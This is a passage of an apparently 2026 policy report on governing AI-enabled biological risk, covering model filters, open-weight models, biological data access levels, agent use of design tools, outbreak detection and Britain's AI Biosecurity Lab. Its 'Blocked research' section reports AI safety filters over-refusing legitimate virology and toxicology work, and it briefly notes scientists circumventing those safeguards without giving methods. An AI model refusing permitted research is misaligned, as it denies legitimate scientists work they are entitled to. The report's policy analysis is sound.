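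The record partly supports each complaint. Anthropic has applied safeguards at CB-1 without proof that they were needed, which a company trying only to cut costs would not do. Independent reviewers agreed with its CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1, but they saw only the public evidence, which Anthropic chose, and they thought this depth of testing would not be enough for more powerful models. Independent testing with full access would address both complaints, since an outsider could find that a developer had understated or exaggerated a danger.

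Secrecy is harder to remedy. Detailing which biological tasks a model can perform could show an attacker where to get help, so some redaction is justified, but it can also hide weak evidence. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. Confidential reporting to a regulator, as in the EU, is a stronger check, provided the regulator employs people who can judge the biology.

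### Blocked research

Researchers complain that the filters also stop legitimate work. The same question about how a virus infects cells may come from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody with no good reason to ask. Since legitimate researchers vastly outnumber attackers, most of the people blocked by even a fairly accurate filter will be innocent.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The filters still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so researchers who study dangerous pathogens probably benefited least.

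Organizations whose biological research is impeded by the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This customer screening has the same weaknesses as the checks that DNA suppliers carry out. Established institutions can prove who they are more easily than a new company or a scientist in a poorer country can, and an insider who intended harm would pass if their institution were approved.

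Verification and filters are imperfect. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some working scientists had circumvented its biological safeguards, though it did not say that they intended harm.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model. If an open-weight model became as capable as Opus 5.5, the controls on Opus 5.5 would do little to stop a determined user, who could switch to the open-weight model.

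The EU Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not models that pose systemic risk. A European threshold therefore applies to an open-weight model of that size, and its developer has to judge the risk before release. The American approach seems to be nearly the opposite. The trade site Forkast reports that the White House framework of August 4, 2026 excludes open-weight models entirely from federal security review. If that is right, the review omits the models whose developers can't correct a mistake after release.

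There are arguments for leaving open-weight models alone. Researchers with confidential data rely on them, a rule that bound only American developers would send users to Chinese models, and the best open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones. The last argument is the weakest, because open-weight models keep improving and may reach a capability threshold soon after closed models do.

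Government testers don't need an agreement with the developer to examine an open-weight model, since they can download it. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly on June 16, 2026. Such a test comes too late to keep the model private, but officials can use the results to estimate how quickly open models are catching up with closed ones. That gives them a rough idea of how long they have to get DNA screening and other controls on materials working before the filters on closed models lose most of their value.

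## Rules for specialized biological AI tools and their training data

Many biological AI tools are open-weight too, because they come from university groups that publish their code and parameters so that other scientists can check and reuse the work. To reduce the risk from these tools, governments have to act on the training data or the decision to publish before the tools are released, and so far they have few binding rules for either.

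### Why rules for large models miss these tools

The European and Californian rules for the largest models mostly do not cover biological tools. A tool that only predicts protein structures is not general-purpose, and it usually needs far less computing power than either law's threshold. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, add that the EU Act excludes models used only for scientific research, which include much of what academic groups build.

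The usual safeguards do not fit these tools well either. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, notes that existing frameworks rely on content filters and refusals designed for language models. A protein design tool takes sequences or structures as input and produces them as output, so it has no conversation in which to refuse. Developers can also build many of these tools with modest computing power and open data, so export controls on advanced chips may make little difference.

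Steph Guerra led a RAND plan on AI and biological weapons in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she worries more about open-source tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. She also thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines and found no enforceable rule that applies to an AI-generated protein design before anyone makes the protein. The survey was done quickly for a hackathon, without legal review. But its result fits the main American rules, since the July 2026 research policy does not cover most computational work and DNA screening begins only when someone orders DNA.

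### A lower computing threshold for biology

To account for the smaller size of biological models, the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10²⁶. Both thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies a 2023 protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six. Its training used about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is still less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. According to Pannu and colleagues, developers have since also trained genomic models above 10²³.

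Computing power is an even poorer guide to danger for biological tools than for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model tends to improve at most things as its developer trains it with more computing power, whereas a biological tool improves mainly at whatever its data describe. A large model trained on plant genomes might exceed the threshold of 10²³ operations without raising concern, while a small one trained on laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses might stay far below it. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, which learn from sequences, use about ten times as much training computation as specialized models such as AlphaFold. A threshold that catches protein language models can therefore easily miss a specialized model with a more worrying purpose.

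The word "primarily" created another gap, because a developer who mixed viral genomes into a much larger collection of ordinary text would have faced only the higher threshold. Still, the order only required reports, so a developer whose harmless model crossed a threshold just had some extra paperwork. Computing thresholds are reasonable for choosing which models officials should look at first, but they are a poor basis for restrictions.

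### The Global Risk Index

The alternative is to examine the tools themselves, as Toby Webster and colleagues did for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025. According to Zakaria, they divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They gathered 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches.

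The researchers judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities and selected 57 of them for a full assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and potential misuses. They gave each of the 57 a composite score based on how much the tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily available it was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) were open source.

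The 13 Red tools make up 23% of those assessed, but this share does not apply to all biological AI tools because the researchers deliberately picked advanced ones. The 13 are only about 1% of the 1,131 tools they found, though some of the tools they did not score could also deserve a Red rating. Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools, so the ratings are best read as a guide to which ones to test.

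Most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, studied more than 360 biological models and found that they scaled rapidly from 2017 to 2021, then notably slowed. If both findings are right, many of the most advanced tools appeared after the rapid scaling ended, which is another reason not to rely on computing power.

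Manlangit and colleagues note that the index does not name the tools it assessed. This is sensible, because a public list of the most worrying tools would help an attacker choose one. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings, and a university can't look up whether its own tool is Red. RAND is now developing the Risk Index Observatory, which would update the assessments continuously, publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though it stresses that a result would not be a safety certificate.

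### Leaving hazardous data out

Developers can try to keep a tool from learning something dangerous by leaving certain data out of its training. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all the main branches of life, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that these exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and left Evo 2 poor at predictions about viruses that infect people.

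Supporters of open science can object that excluding data deprives vaccine researchers of a useful tool without stopping anyone determined to misuse it. Some of the same researchers found that training the open model further on the missing kind of data improved its performance on human viruses. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts also doubt that exclusion would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

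Further training can undo the effect of excluding data from an open model, but it requires data, and some of the most useful data is hard to produce. Anyone can download a published viral genome, but measuring what changes to a virus do takes a laboratory, money and skilled people. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if researchers controlled data of this kind, there would be less reason to worry about releasing models openly. That is plausible, but it means that exclusion on its own is a fairly weak safeguard for an open model.

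### Grading biological data

Training data is a promising place to intervene because biological AI tools depend on it heavily. The National Academies expect these tools to keep learning patterns from large datasets. High-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of their study.

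*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposed controls on a narrow part of this data. The paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues describes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Each level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data, and the levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
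|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or avoid detection | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
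| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on health records in England, works this way. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for training very large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

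Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The rules would cover only new data, but would apply regardless of who paid for the research. They would also specify types and quantities of data, whereas the July 2026 research policy leaves scientists to guess what counts as a "substantial risk". The board would still have to write those specifications, which is probably the hardest part.

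The Axios article *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues instead say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. The endorsement is good evidence that many scientists accept the principle of data controls, but weaker evidence that they accept the framework's five levels.

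The most serious objection to restricting pathogen data is that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and for monitoring endemic diseases and drug resistance. This is the World Health Organization's position, as *Responsible AI in biotechnology* summarizes it. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that most data would stay open and that policymakers should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

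This reply answers much of the objection. The restricted levels concern only viruses, so data on drug-resistant bacteria would remain open. However, BDL-1 includes ordinary genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals or plants, which public health laboratories need to share routinely. The outbreak exception helps only after someone has recognized an outbreak, but sharing may matter most in the first days, when nobody is sure there is one. An automatic exemption for routine surveillance data would address this better than one officials have to declare.

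The levels are also based on the scientifically uncertain assumption that a model needs detailed measurements of what viruses do before it can become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models, including those behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, have made useful predictions from sequences alone. If that approach works for human viruses, restricting only the higher levels would achieve much less.

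The US government could begin without waiting for Congress. As CSET notes, the government owns, helps fund or supports many of the main biological databases, and NIH could attach conditions to its grants. But researchers abroad could still publish the same kind of data, so other countries with large biology programs would eventually need similar rules.

### Vetting users and testing tools before release

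Developers could also limit who uses a risky tool. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed in a January 2026 report for NTI that access should depend on a tool's level of risk, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). *BioTIER* (2026), a study of which biological questions AI models should refuse, similarly recommends opening some sensitive content to verified scientists with institutional oversight. Such verification exists in neighboring fields, but nobody has deployed it systematically for AI biosecurity.

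Vetting conflicts with open science because scientists often need a tool's parameters to reproduce a published result or adapt the tool to their own problem. A five-person university group also has no staff to check applicants. Supporters can answer that only the riskiest tools need vetting, that approved scientists could receive the full parameters, and that public money could pay for a shared service. These measures would make vetting more practical, but they would not affect the Red tools that are already open source.

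Testing before release matters most for tools that developers plan to make open. Pannu and colleagues want testers to look for dangerous capabilities, such as designing a more transmissible virus, instead of checking a tool against a list of pathogens. They would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, since testing for every possible harm would take too much effort. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends setting risk thresholds beforehand and linking them to measures such as tiered access or limits on releasing a model's parameters.

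More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. But in May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published biosecurity assessment by outside evaluators of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

If such tests became compulsory, scientists might wait months for approval to publish, under tests that experts have not agreed on, while a group in another country released a similar tool. Pannu and colleagues recognize that attempts to restrict scientific information face "acute practical and legal challenges", which is partly why they favor narrow tests. A short self-assessment, like RAND's planned calculator, could clear most tools quickly. But the Global Risk Index identified 367 of 1,131 tools as possibly having frontier capabilities. If a similar share of new tools needed a closer look, somebody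 would have to fund a fairly large testing program.

### A Senate bill on biological data

Several bills in Congress aim to produce more biological data for AI. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced S. 4069, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), on March 12. It would give NIST two years to set standards so that certain federally funded researchers produce datasets ready for training AI models. NIST would also inventory existing datasets and set up a public database where agencies could publish new ones. Senator Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a response to global competition.

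The bill contains nothing about biosecurity, misuse or levels of hazard. Its advisory group must include representatives of funding agencies, universities, companies and academic publishers, but need not include a biosecurity specialist. NIST would write cybersecurity frameworks for the agencies and researchers who handle the data. These might prevent theft, but they would not reduce the risk from hazardous data that an agency chose to publish.

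NIST's director could also decide that a dataset is not "AI-ready" even if it meets the definition. A director worried about misuse might use this power to keep a dataset out of the system. But the bill gives no criteria for the decision, and the researchers could still publish the data elsewhere.

A standard for describing datasets could easily add a field for the hazard level, and filling it in would take little effort for the great majority of data, which is at BDL-0. Bloomfield and colleagues think that standardizing data through their levels could also improve the quality of training data.

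The bill had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to AIP's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). It has a House companion, H.R. 7907, and NSCEB's *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource* lists it with a bill for a national network of automated laboratories that would generate more data. In June, Young and three other senators introduced the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have the Energy Department create a central resource for access to biological data. If these bills pass unchanged, agencies could publish a lot of new data before anyone has decided which small part to withhold.

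### An agent that operates biological tools

Suppose a student with no training in biology asks a general-purpose AI agent to make an enzyme more stable. (An agent is a system that plans a task and uses software to carry it out.) The agent chooses a protein design tool, prepares the input, runs the tool, discards the weak results and tries again. The student gets a design without learning how to use the tool.

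This harmless example is difficult to fit into rules that treat general-purpose models and biological tools separately, because testing each one alone would not measure what the student could do with both. Evaluators who tested only the agent might find that it could explain protein design but not do it well, while those who tested only the tool might conclude that beginners could not misuse it because it was so hard to use.

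The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that AI agents using biological tools could lower the barriers for beginners and help experts develop more advanced threats. It cites a June RAND assessment in which agents could already carry out initial steps in choosing and operating several biological tools. The forum calls its conclusions preliminary, and most of them rest on conversations with experts.

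The forum recommends testing agents and tools together. *From capability uplift to capability governance* suggests asking whether a combination adds speed, scale, access or autonomy. The forum also doubts that safeguards built into individual tools will be enough. For riskier work, it suggests access limits, extra authorization, logs and human review. Monitoring would have to cover the agent's use of software and data, because a single exchange with the user may reveal very little.

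The distinction between the two kinds of AI still helps decide who should do what. The agent's developer can see how customers use it if it runs on the developer's servers. The tool's makers decide what data to train on and whether to publish the parameters. But both may fail to notice when the agent and tool together become more dangerous. For example, a company could test its agent in January, and a university could release a much better design tool in March. The company's customers could then do more, although the company had changed nothing and might have no reason to repeat its tests.

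Developers could use an up-to-date index of tools to decide when to test again. The forum's members make the agents, so they have an interest in how governments divide this work. The forum accepts that some of its members are well placed to test combinations, but says that developers are not in a position to monitor all biological tools. This seems fair, because hundreds of groups in dozens of countries produce the tools. A government or an organization such as RAND would have to monitor them.

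If both the agent and the tool are open and run on the user's own computer, no company can monitor or stop the work. For such cases, the forum points to screening of DNA orders and controls on hazardous datasets.

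## Detection, countermeasures and who is in charge

Someone who runs an open-weight agent and an open design tool on a private computer, and then finds a DNA supplier that does not screen orders, may get past every control on research, models and DNA. If an outbreak follows, the state has to detect it, trace its source and protect people from it. AI can help with some of this, although many of the systems governments discuss are still only planned. The United States also has to decide which officials would be in charge.

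### Noticing an outbreak

Most disease surveillance starts when a sick person sees a doctor, who orders a test and reports the result. This takes days, and an ordinary test detects only the pathogen it was designed to find. Sampling sewage can be quicker. In Bethel, Alaska, a tribal health organization's wastewater program detected influenza A up to 10 days before clinical data confirmed it, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect a previously unknown virus, including one designed with AI.

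Sequencing produces far more data than people can read, so AI is well suited to analyzing it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth priority in the commission's program for developing defensive technology. The commission thinks AI can spot unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health data that different organizations now hold separately, but it lists this as something for the government to invest in, not as a system already in use. Britain is at a similar stage. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* competition offered up to £2 million for work on subjects including biosurveillance and AI for diagnostics and vaccines. The government expected to fund five to seven proposals, and applications closed in June 2026.

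False alarms will limit how useful such software is. Suppose 500 sites each test one sample a day, and the software wrongly flags one normal sample in 1,000. Officials would face a false alarm every two days on average, while a real attack might never come. Software that readily detects unfamiliar organisms may have a higher error rate, because sewage and city air contain many harmless microbes that nobody has cataloged. BioWatch, the American air-sampling program, lost trust for much the same reason.

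In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, a February 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Friedrichs calls for the government to shut down BioWatch. He was the first director of the White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022. He says that BioWatch was last updated in 2011 and that the government still relies on faxes to share some public health data. The CSIS working group behind the report recommends that CDC combine wastewater monitoring, metagenomic sequencing and genetic testing of travelers in a single system.

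Some of the gaps aren't technological, and better software can't close them. Friedrichs reports that American withdrawal from the World Health Organization has cut the international samples available to the country by 60%.

### Tracing the source

After health officials find an unusual outbreak, investigators have to determine whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate and, if it is not natural, where the agent came from. This work is called attribution. Investigators can compare the agent's genome with known strains and look for signs of engineering. Laboratories often have their own habits in how they assemble DNA, so investigators can use software trained to recognize these habits to estimate where an engineered organism was made.

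The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has a program called Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) for detecting engineered organisms. *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), a report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall at Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that Congress pay to turn FELIX into a standing operational service. The service would have a national library of engineering signatures from laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and new tools for recognizing agents designed with AI. Britain has a forensic laboratory network, which the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list among the successes of its biosecurity strategy.

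AI design could make attribution harder. If laboratories in many countries use the same tool, their designs may carry more traces of the tool than of the laboratory. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense therefore recommends watermarking, in which a design tool puts a detectable pattern into every sequence it generates. This would help most with tools that companies run on their own servers, because the company could match a watermarked sequence to a customer's account. A watermark from a downloaded tool would identify the tool but not the user, and copies downloaded before the developer added watermarks would generate sequences without them.

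Even a perfect match between an organism and a laboratory does not establish intent, because an employee could have stolen the organism or released it by accident. Establishing intent requires intelligence work. Friedrichs notes that the government has eliminated the unit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that focused on biological threats, and argues that this makes it harder to identify attackers and hold them accountable.

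### Vaccines, drugs and the stockpile

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostics used against a biological threat. AI companies have done more on these than on surveillance or attribution, at least at the design stage. Google DeepMind launched a bioresilience program in July 2026 with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and said it had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity groups and others, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Isomorphic has set up a unit to use its drug design system quickly in a new outbreak. Its partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an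 early step in making a drug.

Even a good design needs lengthy human testing and manufacturing before it becomes a treatment. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days from the first genetic sequence to the first public doses, and design takes 20 of them. An AI model that halves the design time saves ten days. Friedrichs wants countermeasures ready within 100 days, the goal the 2022 national strategy set for vaccines. Meeting that goal in this example would require much faster trials and production. The Belfer Center report addresses trials more directly, proposing to require major hospitals to keep staff and contracts ready for clinical trials and to create an emergency authority to speed the trials up.

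The government also has to be willing to pay for countermeasures against unfamiliar threats. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* points out that Project BioShield, the main federal fund for buying countermeasures, can spend money only on those against agents that the government has formally determined to be a material threat. Nobody can make that determination about a virus that does not exist yet, and the select agent list has the same weakness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the US Senate Request for Information (RFI) on PAHPA Reauthorization* (2023) gave highest priority to a "Disease X" program to develop countermeasures against unknown viruses. The Belfer report similarly recommends prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause trouble, which manufacturers could adapt once they knew the actual virus.

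American policy has moved the other way on mRNA, which is one of the most adaptable technologies and a faster way to make vaccines than older methods. According to Friedrichs, the administration has eliminated the health department's funding for research involving mRNA. It also proposed cutting the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop countermeasures, by 35%. A cut that large could easily matter more than any improvement in AI design.

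The Strategic National Stockpile holds supplies for emergencies. The National Defense University's *Taking Stock of the National Stockpile* calls it static and antiquated. AI might help officials predict what to buy, but the stockpile can't hold a vaccine for a pathogen nobody has seen. The Belfer report proposes a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve (NSBRR), modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance to lend aircraft to the military in a crisis. Biotechnology companies would similarly commit design teams, computing power, development staff and factories. The reserve would add to the stockpile without replacing it, because a hospital that needs masks and antibiotics immediately can't wait for a factory to change its production line.

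| Instrument | In use now | Planned or in development | What AI is unlikely to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Wastewater sampling; metagenomic tests in some British hospitals | AI that finds unusual patterns across human, animal and plant data | Samples that nobody collects or shares |
| Attribution | Forensic laboratories | A standing version of FELIX; watermarks in design tools | Evidence of who meant harm |
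| Countermeasures | AI design of candidate proteins and drugs | Company units for emergency drug design; prototype vaccines | Slow trials and limited factories |
| Stockpiles | Warehouses of supplies | A reserve of company capacity | Stocks against an unknown pathogen |

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to turn some of these plans into working systems. The lab is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that builds on the country's 2023 strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organization. The lab's first two tasks are to improve early detection of biological threats and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

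The Cabinet Office describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million, but only £100 million is government money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense program. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) emphasizes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing no cash. The lab can't use model credits to pay biologists or buy sequencing machines, so the money for those has to come from the government's £100 million and from philanthropists the government hopes to attract.

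Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, a weaker promise than the other two companies made. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute its models and expertise.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. The government wants it to recruit people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and to act as quickly as those companies do. It will work with the agencies responsible for human health, animal and plant health, and defense science. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. The lab has funding, but the announcement named no director, site or opening date.

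A separate £65 million will pay for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Both sums are small compared with the £1 billion that Britain is investing in physical facilities, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. That balance seems sensible, since laboratories have to confirm any outbreak that an AI system detects.

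### Relying on the companies a state assesses

The same announcement included another £120 million for AISI. Britain is accepting large contributions from companies while AISI, another of its institutions, tests whether their models are safe.

There is a good practical case for the arrangement. The models that ordinary customers can use block much of the biology that a vaccine designer needs, so the lab could not do its job with a normal subscription. Anthropic, for example, does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, as Axios reported in August. The lab would not need permission to use open-weight models, but they have usually been less capable. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense adds that developers and agencies need each other, because developers can't build good safeguards without the government's knowledge of biological threats, and agencies can't understand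 advanced models without using them.

Governments also depend on companies they regulate in other fields. They buy vaccines from manufacturers whose products their regulators inspect, and few people conclude that they should stop. In Britain, the lab and AISI are separate organizations, and the government funds AISI. Close relations have also given AISI access that other governments lack. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. AISI has received £360 million from the government, while its American counterpart was to get about $10 million in 2026.

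The arrangement is flawed because AISI lacks the powers of a medicines regulator, which can refuse to license a vaccine and make the manufacturer hand over its data. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A company that disliked a finding could already decline the next test, and now it could also give the lab less support. Nobody has reported a company threatening to do so, but officials might soften a judgment even without a threat.

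Credits also tie the lab to particular suppliers. If its engineers build a surveillance system around one company's model, moving it to another may be expensive, and the company can set the price when the credits run out. The people involved are also closely connected. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, notes that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Britain wants to be an "honest broker" in AI, which will be harder if other governments think it is too close to the companies.

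The lab's dependence seems acceptable, because the alternative is probably a lab with worse tools. AISI's need for the companies' consent to test their models is a more serious problem. A legal right to test models before release would largely fix this, since companies could no longer use access as leverage. The lab could protect itself by designing its systems to work with several models and by publishing the terms of the credits it receives.

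### Who is in charge in Washington

The United States has had trouble keeping anyone in charge of biodefense, though its own reviews have repeatedly advised it to. The Trump administration moved the work of the White House pandemic office into the National Security Council, which already handled other parts of biodefense. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* defends the logic of the move, because a separate office had split pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense. But it also notes that the administration has cut staff, leaving fewer White House officials to deal with a biological event.

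The health department's preparedness arm, ASPR, would run much of the medical response. On July 15, 2026, the Senate held hearings for Sean Kaufman, the nominee to lead ASPR, and for the nominee to lead CDC, according to the National Law Review's *McDermott+ Check-Up* (2026). Robert Kadlec is responsible for the Pentagon's policy on biological defense. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) describes the March event where he presented the Pentagon's work on deterring biological weapons. The Commerce Department tests AI models and is to certify DNA screening tools, and the FBI receives reports of suspicious orders. Each agency has an assigned role, but it is much less clear who would settle a disagreement between agencies during a crisis.

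The administration has also shifted responsibility for disaster planning toward state and local governments. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, from the association of state health officials (ASTHO), says that under Executive Order 14239 states would manage their own readiness, including supplies of protective equipment and countermeasures. One argument for this is that local officials know their hospitals best, and Bethel's wastewater program shows what a local organization can do. But according to Friedrichs, the federal government used to pay for more than 80% of state and local response capabilities and has cut that money by half or more. Unless states replace it, they will have at least 40% less to spend while doing more of the work.

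An opinion article in the Washington Examiner supporting the administration argues that reorganizing the health department, returning CDC to its core mission and making ASPR the backbone of biodefense have improved preparedness. A simpler organization may well respond faster, but the proposed budget cuts are harder to defend on those grounds. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut biodefense funding of about $30.3 billion by $3.4 billion, or 11%. Friedrichs considers that figure an underestimate because it leaves out wider cuts to science and public health.

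### The lapsed preparedness law and two bills

ASPR and BARDA both depend on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, or PAHPA. The law also authorizes the stockpile and the programs that prepare hospitals and health departments for emergencies (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)*, 2025). Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019 but let it lapse at the end of 2023, and many of its powers have since relied on temporary extensions in spending bills (Reiling, *Twenty years of PAHPA*, 2026). Agencies can keep working this way, but a company deciding whether to build a factory for a vaccine that only the government will buy needs to know that the government will still have the power to buy it in five years.

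On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a House bill to renew the law. The bill would secure the main federal programs, strengthen the stockpile and reinforce congressional oversight, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Very little time remains to pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

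S. 3741, the Senate bill to require DNA screening, would also order a review of federal biosecurity authorities and a plan to close gaps in them. According to the Congressional Research Service, another Senate bill, S. 4363, would require the next biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineered biology and examine how to modernize the relevant laws, regulations and programs. Officials can currently treat engineered organisms as one threat among many in that assessment or leave them out.

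A map of federal authorities would be useful because AI involves departments that rarely work together. Friedrichs points out that no single body oversees biological research laboratories, and that the health, agriculture and environment agencies each have a partial role. If an automated laboratory run by an AI agent had an accident, lawyers might first have to work out which agency could inspect it. But both bills would mostly produce more reports, and the government already has many on this subject. A map would change little unless someone had the authority to move money and duties afterwards.

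### Four plans for the whole system

In 2026, RAND, the Belfer Center, CSIS and Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, all published plans to organize these instruments into one system.

The plan in RAND (2026) concentrates on events at least ten times as large as COVID-19, which has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Its nine proposed measures fall into four groups: controlling access to hazardous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse and deterring people from attempting it.

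The groups of measures work against different attackers, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Limits on information and materials might stop an individual with little money or training. An organization with more resources could get around them, so RAND would rely on detecting its preparations. Access controls might not work at all against a state, because it can train its own models and make its own DNA. The state would have to be persuaded that it would lose too much and achieve too little by attacking. This is why RAND counts public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a response.

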